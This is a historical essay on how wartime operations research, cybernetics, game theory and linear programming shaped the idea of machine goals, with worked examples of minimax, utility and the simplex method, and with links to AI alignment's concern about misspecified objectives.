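# How Cold War war games and operations research shaped ideas about machine goals

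## Machine goals and how influence is traced

Between about 1940 and 1965, mathematicians, engineers and social scientists, many of them working for the military, developed new ways of stating what a weapon, an air force or a computer program should achieve. Some did operations research, which uses measurement and mathematics to choose between ways of carrying out an operation. Others developed game theory, the mathematics of conflict, ran war games, or wrote the first programs in artificial intelligence (AI). The groups overlapped. People now casually say that a machine "wants" or "optimizes" something, and historians can fairly ask how much of that way of speaking came from these groups. The question also matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Much alignment work treats a goal as a quantity to maximize, and some of it treats a situation as a contest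 against an opponent. Both habits were common in Cold War research.

Many of the people concerned worked for the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. According to RAND's *Our History*, the organization began in 1946 as Project RAND, which the US Army Air Forces set up under contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company to keep wartime civilian scientists working on military problems. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948, funded mainly by the newly formed Air Force.

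### Three ways to give a machine a goal

A household thermostat has a very simple goal. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it turns the heat on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. The 20 degrees is a set point, and the loop from measured error to correction is negative feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) based a definition of purpose on this loop. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward some final condition, and that all such behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point to steer it. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move toward no particular final state, even though its maker had a purpose.

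They also described how such a machine goes wrong. Suppose it steers toward a moving light and overshoots. The error now points the other way and is larger, so the machine swings back harder and overshoots again, and its swings widen until it misses the light altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. Both the machine and the patient have the right target but fail to control their movement toward it.

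A navigation app has a different type of goal. It estimates the travel time of many routes and picks the quickest. No particular time counts as success, because a quicker route would always be better. The app's goal is an objective function, a formula that scores each possible plan, and the best plan is the one with the best score. This type of goal typically fails through a misspecified objective, which is a formula that leaves out or distorts something its designers care about. If the formula counts minutes but leaves out the primary school on a side street, the app will follow the formula correctly and send lorries past the school to save eleven seconds.

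A program that solves sudoku puzzles tests whether every row, column and box contains each digit once. It tries entries and backs out of dead ends until a grid passes, then stops, because any valid grid is as good as another. It needs neither a set point nor a score. The Homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1947, falls somewhere between this program and the thermostat. Its four interconnected electrical units shifted until they reached a pattern of currents that could withstand outside disturbance. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro describes it as a model of goal-directed search that has become central in AI.

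The differences show up when the machine gets more powerful. A faster processor doesn't make a thermostat heat the room any further, and it only makes a sudoku program finish sooner. But a maximizer with more computing power keeps finding higher scores, perhaps some of them in ways its designers never imagined.

With a little algebra, though, anyone can rewrite all three goals as scores. The thermostat's score can be minus the distance from 20 degrees, and a valid sudoku grid can score 1 and every other grid 0. This is mathematically sound, but it risks misleading historians because it makes every goal-directed machine look like a maximizer, including those whose builders never wrote down a score.

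"Wants" is a looser word than "optimizes". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps people predict what the machine will do or repair it. He ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He granted that this vocabulary is of little use for a thermostat, and said he chose the example partly to provoke.

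McCarthy's better example was his own heating system. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve had stuck. McCarthy expected people who maintain large computer systems to reason in the same way, asking whether the system "believes" that a user's quota has run out before they read any code. An engineer can say that a controller wants the water off without supposing that it maximizes anything, so the spread of the word "wants" is poor evidence for the spread of the mathematics of maximization.

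### Utility, zero-sum games and minimax

The mathematics has its own vocabulary, and *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer by the RAND mathematician J. D. Williams (1954), is a good place to see it in use. Williams assumed that his readers knew only arithmetic, and he was unusually frank about what the theory took for granted.

He began with payoffs, the numbers that record how much each player gains or loses. In a zero-sum game, one side gains whatever the other loses. If you win $10 from me at two-handed poker, I lose $10. If the winner puts a tenth of the pot toward drinks, the payoffs no longer add up to zero. A game whose payoffs always add up to some other fixed amount is called constant-sum and is played the same way. When chance affects the outcome, the payoff is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

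Averages can mislead, as Williams showed with two bets that both average zero. One is an even chance of winning or losing $1, the other an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. A player with limited funds may reasonably fear the larger bet, which could ruin him. The remedy is to replace dollars with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, and then to choose the action with the highest average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that preferences meeting a few conditions of consistency always fit this rule, called expected utility maximization. But Williams pointed out that once each player's numbers reflect what the outcomes are worth to that player, the two sets of numbers will seldom cancel, and the game will probably stop being zero-sum. The theory of zero-sum games, the tidiest part of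 game theory, therefore applies to cases in which the players' real preferences are exact opposites.

For those cases the theory offers minimax: choose so that the worst the opponent can do to you is as mild as possible. A small example shows how it works. An attacker can go North, to a site worth 4 if it is unguarded, or South, to a site worth 2. The defender can guard only one of them, and an attack on a guarded site gains nothing. The attacker's gains, which are the defender's losses, are these:

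| | Defender guards North | Defender guards South |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes North | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker goes South | 2 | 0 |

Neither side can safely make the same choice every time. An attacker who always goes North, or always South, will meet a guard there and get 0. A defender who always guards North will lose 2 every time. Each side therefore does better to choose at random, with carefully chosen odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

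Let the attacker go North with probability *p*. If the defender guards North, only attacks on South succeed, and the attacker averages 2(1 − *p*). If the defender guards South, the average is 4*p*. Raising *p* helps in one case and hurts in the other, so the smaller of the two averages is largest where they are equal:

2(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 1/3.

The attacker goes North one time in three and averages 4/3 whatever the defender does. If the defender guards North with probability *q*, the defender loses an average of 4(1 − *q*) when the attacker goes North and 2*q* when the attacker goes South. Both losses equal 4/3 when *q* = 2/3. The attacker can guarantee an average of at least 4/3 and the defender can keep the attacker from averaging more, so 4/3 is the value of the game.

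The attacker should mostly go for the less valuable site because the defender is mostly at the other one. Williams worked the same problem with two installations, one three times as valuable as the other. The defender should favour the valuable one at odds of 3 to 1, and the attacker should favour the lesser one at the same odds. In general, if the sites are worth *a* and *b*, the attacker goes to the site worth *a* with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), and the value of the game is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). Neither side needs to hide these odds, only its particular choice on the day.

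The player who uses minimax gets this safety but gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent. Against a defender who guards North every time, the attacker could go South every time and collect 2, while the safe mixture still yields only 4/3. This sacrifice is easier to justify against an enemy air force than when there is no opponent at all, but Williams was willing to use the theory there too, treating Nature as the other player. In one of his examples, a man sells umbrellas and sunglasses at a baseball stadium. If he stocks for rain, he makes $250 on a wet day and loses $150 on a fine one. If he stocks for sun, he makes $350 on a fine day and loses $150 on a wet one. The minimax answer is to put five-ninths of his money into the rainy-day stock and four-ninths into the other, for a steady profit of $72.22 in any weather. Yet if he knew that it rained on half of all days, he could average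 $100 a day by stocking for sun every time. In that case, treating the weather as an opponent trying to ruin him costs him almost $28 a day.

Someone still has to choose what the numbers in the table measure. Williams called this difficulty "criterion-trouble" and illustrated it with a housewife who has $5 to spend on meat. She might want the most pounds, the most variety, the most protein or the least cooking, and she would buy different meat for each aim. Williams wrote that game theory gives very definite advice on how to act on the measurements but none on what to measure.

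### Game theory, war games and simulation

Histories often use the word "game" for game theory, war games and simulations without distinguishing them. Game theory is a branch of mathematics. McKinsey (1952) described its problem in the RAND textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Games* as how each agent in a conflict should maximize its expected gain. A war game is an exercise in which people or programs make the decisions of opposing sides under set rules. A simulation is a working imitation of a system, run to see how the system or the people in it behave.

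The North and South problem can illustrate all three methods. A game theorist derives 4/3 and stops there. Someone running a war game seats two officers on either side of a screen and watches what they do. If the defending colonel guards North every time because its loss would look worse in a report, the researcher learns something about how colonels behave that algebra could not have shown. Someone running a simulation fixes the behaviour in advance, say an attacker who always goes North and a defender who tosses a coin, has a computer play ten thousand rounds, and gets an average close to 2. That average is the result of those two rules and can't be used to decide which rule to adopt.

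The economist Martin Shubik knew both gaming and game theory well. In *On Gaming and Game Theory*, Shubik (1972) called them "extremely different yet highly related" and explained the theory to people whose main concern was gaming. Schwabe (1994) was blunter about the limits of gaming in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, writing that gaming is not a method for solving a problem, but that a good game yields better understanding.

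Publicity tends to blur the distinction between wargaming and game theory. RAND's brochure *A focus on gaming for research* moves in a few sentences from seventy years of wargaming to the game theory of the 1950s and its Nobel laureates, and then to the Washington-Moscow hotline, an idea that came out of a RAND game in 1961. A reader could easily credit the hotline to game theory. Anyone who claims that "games" shaped AI has to specify which of the three activities they mean.

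### Four grades of evidence

Claims of influence also rest on different kinds of evidence. The same people may have done both pieces of work, a later document may cite an earlier one, the two may use the same mathematics, or they may only resemble each other.

The 1943 essay on purpose is a clear case of the same people working on both war problems and machine goals. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a goal. He later warned about machines built to win war games.

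A shared employer is weaker evidence of influence. RAND notes that six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, had already appeared as RAND reports. RAND therefore employed people in both early AI and game theory, but this does not show that the programmers took anything from the game theorists.

Vahrenkamp (2019), in *Nominal Science without Data*, gives a reason to take this gap seriously. He finds that game theory, operations research and the digital computer came out of the same institutions, with the same promoters and funders and with von Neumann at the centre. He also argues that the two theories had hardly any real applications, and that talk of application was "only decoration". If he is right, shared institutions and funding are poor evidence of what anyone used. But his complaint is that the models solved no practical problems, and they could still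 have influenced how people thought, for example by teaching them to write down a general's aims as a table of numbers. Vahrenkamp holds that these mathematicians brought in a view of society as "a space of numbers".

A citation is better evidence of influence, provided one checks what it is for. McCarthy's 1979 paper cites von Neumann on cellular automata, which are grids of simple machines in which a pattern can copy itself. The citation is evidence only about that idea, so it doesn't show that game theory influenced McCarthy's ideas about what machines want.

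Shared mathematics is harder to weigh as evidence of influence. RAND analysts were studying the attack and defence of targets several years before the primer appeared. In *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949) looked for the best strategies when each side knows the other's capacities but not its choice. Because both the memorandum and the primer came from RAND, a connection between them is likely. But anyone who works through the problem of two targets and one guard will arrive at *ab*/(*a* + *b*), even if they have never heard of RAND. A match is stronger evidence when the mathematics is unusual, and "choose the action with the highest average score" is a common rule.

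Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence of influence. Ashby's Homeostat searched for a stable state, and later AI programs search for solutions. To show that the Homeostat influenced those programs, a historian would need evidence that a programmer had read Ashby, or at least worked with someone who had.

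## Operations research and feedback, 1940–1948

Operations researchers in the Second World War had to decide how to score an operation before they could say how to improve it. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, called such a score a measure of effectiveness, and thought choosing it was often the most important decision in an analysis. Both men had served in the US Navy's Operations Research Group, and they first published the book in classified form just after the war.

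### Guns, convoys and mess kits

At the beginning of the war, air attacks in the Mediterranean seriously damaged a great number of British merchant ships. Some ships were then given anti-aircraft guns and crews to fire them, but guns were scarce and the crews had little training. They shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks, and the argument over whether to keep installing guns lasted nearly a year. Analysts then realized that the guns should be judged by how well they protected ships, not by how many planes they shot down. They compared ships that fired with ships that had no gun or didn't use it. Gunfire made the pilots bomb less accurately, and it cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half.

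The comparison was uncontrolled, so ships that managed to fire may also have had more warning or better crews. Morse and Kimball themselves cautioned that naive statistics on uncontrolled operations can lead to serious errors. Their convoy study came closer to a test. An attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so a large convoy lost a smaller share of its ships. If an attack sank three ships, for example, a convoy of 30 lost a tenth of its ships and a convoy of 60 lost a twentieth. Large convoys seemed no better when measured by losses per attack, but once the analysts measured the percentage of ships lost, they predicted that larger convoys would do better. The authority that controlled the convoys tried larger ones, and the results matched the prediction.

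"Ships saved" was a better score for the guns than "planes shot down", but it was still incomplete. In *The Analysts' Bookshelf*, the RAND statistician Mood (1953) reviewed Morse and Kimball's book and asked how anyone could have decided about the guns without estimating how often planes attacked each ship. He also wanted the costs of installation and upkeep, the value of the same guns elsewhere, and a comparison with other ways of protecting ships. Morse and Kimball did count costs when they assessed the nets that merchant ships hung out to stop torpedoes. The nets stopped 44% of torpedoes on paper, but equipping the 590 ships that carried them cost about twice as much as the three or four ships and cargoes they had saved, and the analysts recommended fitting no more. Kills nevertheless remained a popular score. *Inadequacy of Cost per 'Kill' as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957), published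 in *Operations Research*, warned that this common measure can mislead when the parts of a defence affect one another.

Mood treated the book's simplest example more playfully. An analyst on his first day at a field station saw soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits. They had two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, although washing took three times as long. He suggested using three for washing and one for rinsing, and the queue almost disappeared. Mood continued the story in the voice of an invented mess sergeant. Bacteria multiplied in the single rinsing tub, and nearly a third of the unit came down with bellyache. The sergeant got rid of the analyst and switched to three rinsing tubs, which produced a long queue, and his commander approved because standing in line was good for the men's legs. The analyst in Mood's joke has a misspecified objective, because he aimed only to shorten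 the queue and forgot that the men were there to get their kits clean.

To compare different uses of aircraft against U-boats, Morse and Kimball converted the results into merchant ships saved. In late 1942, a hundred sorties over the Bay of Biscay sank about half a U-boat, and they counted each U-boat sunk as six to eight ships saved. The same sorties delayed other U-boats by about a month in all, which they counted as one more ship. The total was between four and five ships, far fewer than aircraft saved by protecting threatened convoys but more than they saved by bombing U-boat bases. For raids on cities, Morse and Kimball distrusted money as a unit and suggested counting the man-months the enemy would need to replace his losses. They thought destroying housing was perhaps less important than destroying munitions factories, unless it made munitions workers less efficient. Man-months are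 a reasonable measure of damage to a war economy, but a planner who treated that damage as the whole purpose of a raid would have left out the people killed.

For Morse and Kimball, such a number was only one input to a decision. The analyst supplied what they called a quantitative basis, and the executive weighed it with politics, morale and tradition before deciding. Sometimes the executive also had to help choose the measure, since a traffic study might aim for fewer accidents, more traffic or a ratio of the two. The executive's judgment is a safeguard that is easy to lose when a program maximizes an objective function, because the program has no executive to consider what the function leaves out.

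They also observed that a small change in one side's tactics often provokes a new kind of countermove from the enemy, and added in brackets that readers could substitute "customer" or "competitor" for "enemy". They meant only that customers react too, which is true, but unlike an enemy, a customer who stops buying is not trying to defeat the shop.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. A gunner who assumed the plane would fly straight would miss if the pilot swerved. In September 1940 Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research, and he and Bigelow set out to predict the swerves. The historian of science Peter Galison described their device in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), an interview with Najafi.

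Radar first recorded the plane's track for several tens of seconds. The machine began each run with no data, because Wiener had found that statistics from one pilot were a poor guide to another. He treated pilot and aircraft as one source of movement. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference whether the cause was the pilot's handling, a fault in the design or gusts of wind. Engineers of the period called anything they studied this way, by its inputs and outputs, a black box.

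From the pattern the machine had to work out one future position for the gunner to aim at. Wiener's rule was to minimize the mean squared error: take the gap between the predicted and the actual position, square it, and make the average of these squares as small as possible. A simplified case shows what the rule does. Let *x* be the plane's distance to the right of its average course now, and *y* its distance to the right when the shell arrives. Both average zero, both have variance σ² (the average of the squared distance), and ρ is the correlation between them. If the machine predicts that *y* will be *w* times *x*, the mean squared error is

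σ²(1 − 2*w*ρ + *w*²),

which is smallest when *w* = ρ, and then equals σ²(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.9, a plane now 100 metres to the right will probably be about 90 metres to the right when the shell arrives, and the mean squared error is only 19% of what it would be if the gunner always aimed at the average course. With a correlation of 0.1 the best prediction is 10 metres, and the error is 99% of that figure. Wiener's full theory gave a weight to every moment of the recorded track and not just to the latest one, but it has the same limit. When a plane's past movements say little about its future ones, even the best weights are hardly better than ignoring the track.

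In practice the machine could never predict a plane's path more than a couple of seconds ahead. Gunners needed up to 20 seconds, so it was no use to them. Yet the officials who saw it found even those short predictions uncanny, as if the machine had guessed what the pilot meant to do.

Squared error is also an imperfect substitute for what a gunner wants. Suppose that a pilot always breaks 100 metres to the left or right, with equal chances. A gunner who aims down the middle always misses by 100 metres, for a mean squared error of 10,000. A gunner who always aims left hits half the time and misses by 200 metres the other half, for a mean squared error of 20,000. The objective function in Wiener's predictor was to minimize mean squared error, which in this case leads to the wrong aim, down the middle. This problem does not arise when the likely positions cluster symmetrically around a single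 point, and minimizing squared error is mathematically much easier than maximizing hits.

### Purpose as feedback

Wiener and Bigelow took the same outside view in the 1943 essay that they wrote with the physiologist Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object by its inputs and outputs, leaving its internal structure aside, and they sorted behaviour by a series of either-or divisions:

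| Division | If not | If so |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its own action? | Passive: a thrown object | Active |
| Can an observer interpret the action as directed to a final condition? | Purposeless: a clock | Purposeful |
| Do signals from the goal correct the action on the way? | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog | With feedback |
| Does the object head for where its goal is going to be? | Non-predictive: a bloodhound on a trail | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse |

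Predictions differ in order, depending on how many paths must be forecast. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it forecasts only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, forecasting the paths of both the target and the stone, as an anti-aircraft gunner does with a plane and a shell.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that an object corrects using its error, meaning its current distance from the goal. Many scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. The paper's definition avoids this problem because the error exists and acts in the present, so a machine can have a purpose and still be deterministic.

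The essay's definition of purpose does not require a quantity to maximize. The predictor minimized an average over many possible futures, while the torpedo in the essay only closes a gap. The same people worked with both an objective function and a set point within a few years, but in the essay they based their general account of purpose only on the set point. Margaret Mead later called the essay "the first great paper on cybernetics", as Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* recounts. The field's founding text is therefore poor evidence that machine goals began as quantities to maximize.

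In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition of purpose ruled nothing out. If a purpose is any final condition an observer can read into behaviour, then a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve has the purpose of stopping then, and a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by has the purpose of killing him. A roulette wheel weighted with a little lead on its rim would have a purpose too. According to Najafi and Galison, Wiener and a colleague accepted in reply that the weighted wheel was purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided missile.

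This reply was weaker than it needed to be, because a clock driven by its own spring is active. The essay's condition about feedback provided a better one, since a homing torpedo turns when the ship turns, whereas a brick doesn't change course if the passer-by steps aside. But Taylor was right about the phrase "may be interpreted", and the essay had itself described its broad definition as "relatively vague". Even the stricter definition leaves out where a goal comes from and whether it is the right one, so a torpedo that homes on a friendly ship still counts as purposeful.

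### Galison's thesis and the two devils

Wiener soon applied the black box to Allied gunners as well as enemy pilots. The same mathematics could describe a gunner's delays between deciding, moving the controls and turning the gun. By late 1944 Wiener was willing to reduce each of 14 psychological properties listed by the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring to something that could be modelled with circuits and measured from outside.

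Galison argues that the method came with a picture of the enemy as a cold, rational opponent, so merged with his machine that nobody on the ground could tell man and aircraft apart. He contrasts this with two other wartime pictures, the enemy as a racial inferior and the enemy as an anonymous population far below a bomber. Wiener applied the picture of man merged with machine first to the enemy, then to the gunner on his own side, and then to people in general. Galison's 1994 essay, which a reader quotes on the annotation site Hypothesis, holds that understanding what cybernetic devices meant culturally requires tracing them back to the wartime vision of the pilot as a self-correcting machine.

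In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, however, Wiener (1950) distinguished between two kinds of opponent, which he imagined as devils. In a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, he described the scientist as playing a game against disorganization and asked whether disorganization was a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The Manichaean devil wants to win, and will bluff and change his strategy to do it. The Augustinian devil is only the difficulty of the problem, and cannot change the rules. Wiener thought nature was Augustinian, because it is hard to understand but does not try to outwit anyone. The distinction is an argument against using minimax when there is no opponent, as the stadium vendor in Williams's primer did when he used it against the weather.

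By this test, the pilot in Wiener's mathematics is an Augustinian devil. Wiener assumed that the pilot would keep moving as he had been. He gave the pilot no payoffs and no knowledge of the gun, so the pilot could not, as a real one might, learn how the machine extrapolated and then swerve just as it fired. Galison's claims about Wiener's imagery and the wartime setting are well supported, the latter by evidence that the same people did both pieces of work. But the equations do not include the calculating enemy of game theory, who chooses his move with his opponent's in mind, so later science could not have inherited him from them.

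There are also reasons to doubt that the war determined the character of cybernetics. Feedback is ancient. *The Things We Do* describes how Ktesibios kept the water level in his clock constant with a device much like the one in a flush toilet. In 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry reviewed an account of purpose nearly identical to the 1943 essay's. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch traced that essay to the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis, the body's way of holding its internal conditions steady. Rosenblueth had been Cannon's chief collaborator, a personal link to peacetime medicine as direct as the link through Bigelow to the guns. Wiener (1948) dedicated *Cybernetics*, the book that gave the field its name, to Rosenblueth.

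Galison himself limits the thesis. He told Najafi that the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, yet wearing one does not mean accepting the Nazi system. Similarly, he points out that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used feedback to understand societies, not to kill people. But Galison thinks it is equally wrong to use cybernetics as if it had never had a military setting. He also says that thousands of engineers left the war with experience of black boxes and self-correcting devices. This helps explain why cybernetics spread so fast. It also means that an engineer who thought in terms of feedback in 1948 may not have learned to do so from Wiener.

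In a passage that Schultz (1999) posted to the Nettime mailing list, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles sees a different influence on Wiener, the liberal belief in a rational self with a right to freedom. She sees this belief as in constant tension with his cybernetics. After the war, Wiener refused to do any more military research. He returned to the subject of war as a critic in a 1960 article about machines that learn to play games.

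## Utility, zero-sum games and optimization, 1944–1957

Wiener and Bigelow could measure a prediction's error in metres. Most decisions have no such unit, so when von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, they had to explain what the numbers in a payoff table meant. They used axioms about preferences to do this, and added a full proof in the 1947 second edition. By 1957 mathematicians had also worked out how to maximize a score against an enemy, with limited resources, and over a long series of decisions.

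### The utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person who compares lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known odds. Textbooks now usually state their axioms as four conditions. First, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Second, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Third, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B, which rules out an outcome so terrible that the person would refuse even the tiniest chance of it. The fourth condition, which economists call independence, is that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is, and the same holds for any other odds.

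The theorem is that anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function such that they prefer one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average utility. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

An example shows where the utility numbers come from. A woman would most like a week in Lisbon, then a weekend in Brighton, and would least like to stay at home. Lisbon gets a utility of 1 and home gets 0. If she finds Brighton exactly as good as a 60% chance of Lisbon and a 40% chance of staying at home, Brighton gets 0.6. A raffle ticket offers an 80% chance of Brighton and a 20% chance of Lisbon. By independence, she can swap Brighton for the 60% chance of Lisbon without making the ticket better or worse. The ticket is therefore as good as a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 chance of Lisbon, which is also its average utility. Every ticket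 can be reduced to a chance of Lisbon in this way, and she prefers the ticket with the bigger chance.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had gone further in a 1926 essay that few economists knew. He showed how to derive both a person's utilities and degrees of belief from choices between bets, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took the odds as given, as in a casino. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage combined the two approaches. He showed that a person whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility with personal probabilities, even when nobody knows the odds.

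The theorem proves less than people often assume. It derives numbers from preferences, but doesn't show that the woman consults those numbers, or that an agent has goals at all. Something indifferent between all outcomes meets all four conditions, with the same utility for each outcome. An observer who defines outcomes finely enough can also fit a utility function to any behaviour, even that of Taylor's falling brick, just as anyone can rewrite a thermostat's goal as a score. The theorem also doesn't show that real people meet the conditions. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence.

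A utility function also doesn't show that an agent is selfish, since a nurse may rank outcomes entirely by how the patients fare. It can't show that a situation is zero-sum either, because it concerns only one agent. Adding two people's utilities is meaningless until someone fixes both scales.

Military analysts took an interest almost at once. In 1945 the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had directed the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel, proposed an index of "military worth" to measure an operation's gains and losses. He remarked that military worth was closely related to utility in economics, and advised reading von Neumann and Morgenstern on the subject (quoted in Weintraub 2016, *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, a review of recent histories). RAND was organized on the same lines as Weaver's panel, and many of its early papers on games followed his programme.

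### Why zero-sum games came first

Kenneth Arrow spent a summer at RAND in the late 1940s, when he was a graduate student in economics. He told Kelly (*An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*, 1987) that the halls were full of people working on game theory and that "everybody was fooling with zero-sum games".

There was a good mathematical reason to start there. In 1928 von Neumann had proved the minimax theorem, which covers every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of choices. Let *x* and *y* be the players' mixed strategies and *E*(*x*, *y*) the first player's average gain. Then

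max over *x* of [min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*)].

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the least to which the second player can hold him. The theorem is that the two are always equal, so every such game has a definite value, which was 4/3 for the raid on North and South. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of other games, which dealt with coalitions, was less definite and often allowed many solutions. In 1950 the Princeton mathematician John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but some games have several and the proof doesn't show which one the players should expect.

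In *Games and Simulations*, the RAND analyst Dalkey (1964) recalled that the zero-sum solution appealed to military people because it was optimal and safe, since an enemy who departed from his own best strategy could only help you. It also required no cooperation with the enemy. Solutions to other games usually did, and such cooperation seemed out of place in a war.

RAND's mathematicians studied pursuits between fighters and bombers, as well as duels, including silent ones, in which neither side can hear whether the other has fired. Edwin Paxson, who later led RAND's bomber study, worked with von Neumann on a model of a duel between a submarine and a destroyer, which they scored in tons of shipping. Scoring a duel this way makes it zero-sum by definition, because a ton that one navy loses counts as a ton that the other gains, even if one is desperately short of ships and the other has plenty.

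Vahrenkamp objects that a mixed strategy makes sense only over a long series of plays, whereas history happens once. He imagines RAND advising the government to drop an atomic bomb on Hanoi with probability 0.3 and to invade with probability 0.7. His objection is strong when the score is in tons, because a captain with one ship may not care about the average. It is weaker when the score is in utility, because utilities in the 1947 theorem are defined so that a person prefers the higher average even in a single draw. Game theory needed the utility axioms partly for this reason, although an admiral's utilities are much harder to measure than tons.

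According to Dalkey, the enthusiasm didn't last because interesting military games were far too hard to compute and most wars are not zero-sum. In a nuclear war both sides can lose disastrously, which a zero-sum table cannot represent. By 1957 Kahn and Mann's *Game Theory*, a chapter for a planned RAND book on military planning, defined the subject as the study of any conflict situation and examined games with many players and games that were not zero-sum. RAND mathematicians had already asked two colleagues to play a non-zero-sum game, now called the Prisoner's Dilemma. The zero-sum assumption therefore dominated RAND's game theory for only a few years, and its dominance probably owed as much to what mathematicians could solve as to how anyone saw the Soviet Union.

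### Linear programming

The Air Force also had planning problems with no opponent in them. In 1946 colleagues challenged George Dantzig, a mathematician advising its Comptroller, to mechanize the planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, described his first model as a list of activities, each of which used some items and produced others. The model had no objective function. An enormous number of plans satisfied it, and planners chose among them using ad hoc ground rules from their superiors. By mid-1947 he had decided that the objective must be explicit.

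The result was the linear program, which Dantzig defined as the problem of minimizing or maximizing a function of several variables under constraints, where all the functions are linear. Linear means that doubling the number of planes doubles the pilots needed and the cargo carried.

Take an imaginary airlift with 100 pilots and 120 mechanics. A large plane carries 10 tons a day and needs two pilots and three mechanics. A small plane carries 4 tons and needs one of each. With *L* large planes and *S* small ones, the program is:

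maximize 10*L* + 4*S*
subject to 2*L* + *S* ≤ 100, 3*L* + *S* ≤ 120, *L* ≥ 0 and *S* ≥ 0.

A commander's ground rule might be to use large planes wherever possible. There are only enough mechanics for 40 of them, which would carry 400 tons and leave 20 pilots idle. Small planes alone would also carry 400 tons. The best plan is to use 20 large planes and 60 small ones, which would carry 440 tons.

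On a graph, the feasible plans fill a four-sided region, and one of its corners is always a best plan. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner as long as the score improves. It can start with no planes, move to 40 large ones and then to the mixture, and stop there because no neighbouring corner is better. One can confirm that 440 tons is the limit by valuing each pilot and mechanic at 2 tons. A large plane then uses people worth 10 tons and a small one uses people worth 4, exactly what each carries, so 220 people can't carry more than 440 tons. Finding such values is itself a linear program, called the dual.

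The simplex method made it practical to solve problems that were too large to solve by comparing plans one at a time. Dantzig's favourite example was assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to do it, too many for a computer to have checked even if it had been running since the big bang. By 1981 a computer using the simplex method could solve the problem in about a second.

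Dantzig thought that being able to compute a best plan changed what people could mean by a goal. Before 1947, he argued, planners could not do this, so they did not state general goals and confused their objectives with their ground rules. In his example, a military commander asked for the goal would say it was to win the war. When pressed, a Navy man would want battleships and an Air Force general a great fleet of bombers, and these means would become goals in their own right. Dantzig later wrote in *Linear Programming* that he had decided to discard the ground rules and replace them with an objective function.

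Dantzig's break with the planners was real but narrower than his most sweeping statements suggest. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Dantzig, warns against crediting him with the idea of an explicit objective. Wiener's predictor had minimized an explicit average during the war, and Dantzig's doctoral thesis contained a linear objective. Leonid Kantorovich had proposed similar methods for Soviet planning in 1939, although Western researchers learned of them only two decades later. Dantzig contributed a way to put an explicit objective into large-scale planning and then compute the answer. A program that maximizes the number of bombers still makes the general's mistake of treating a means as the goal.

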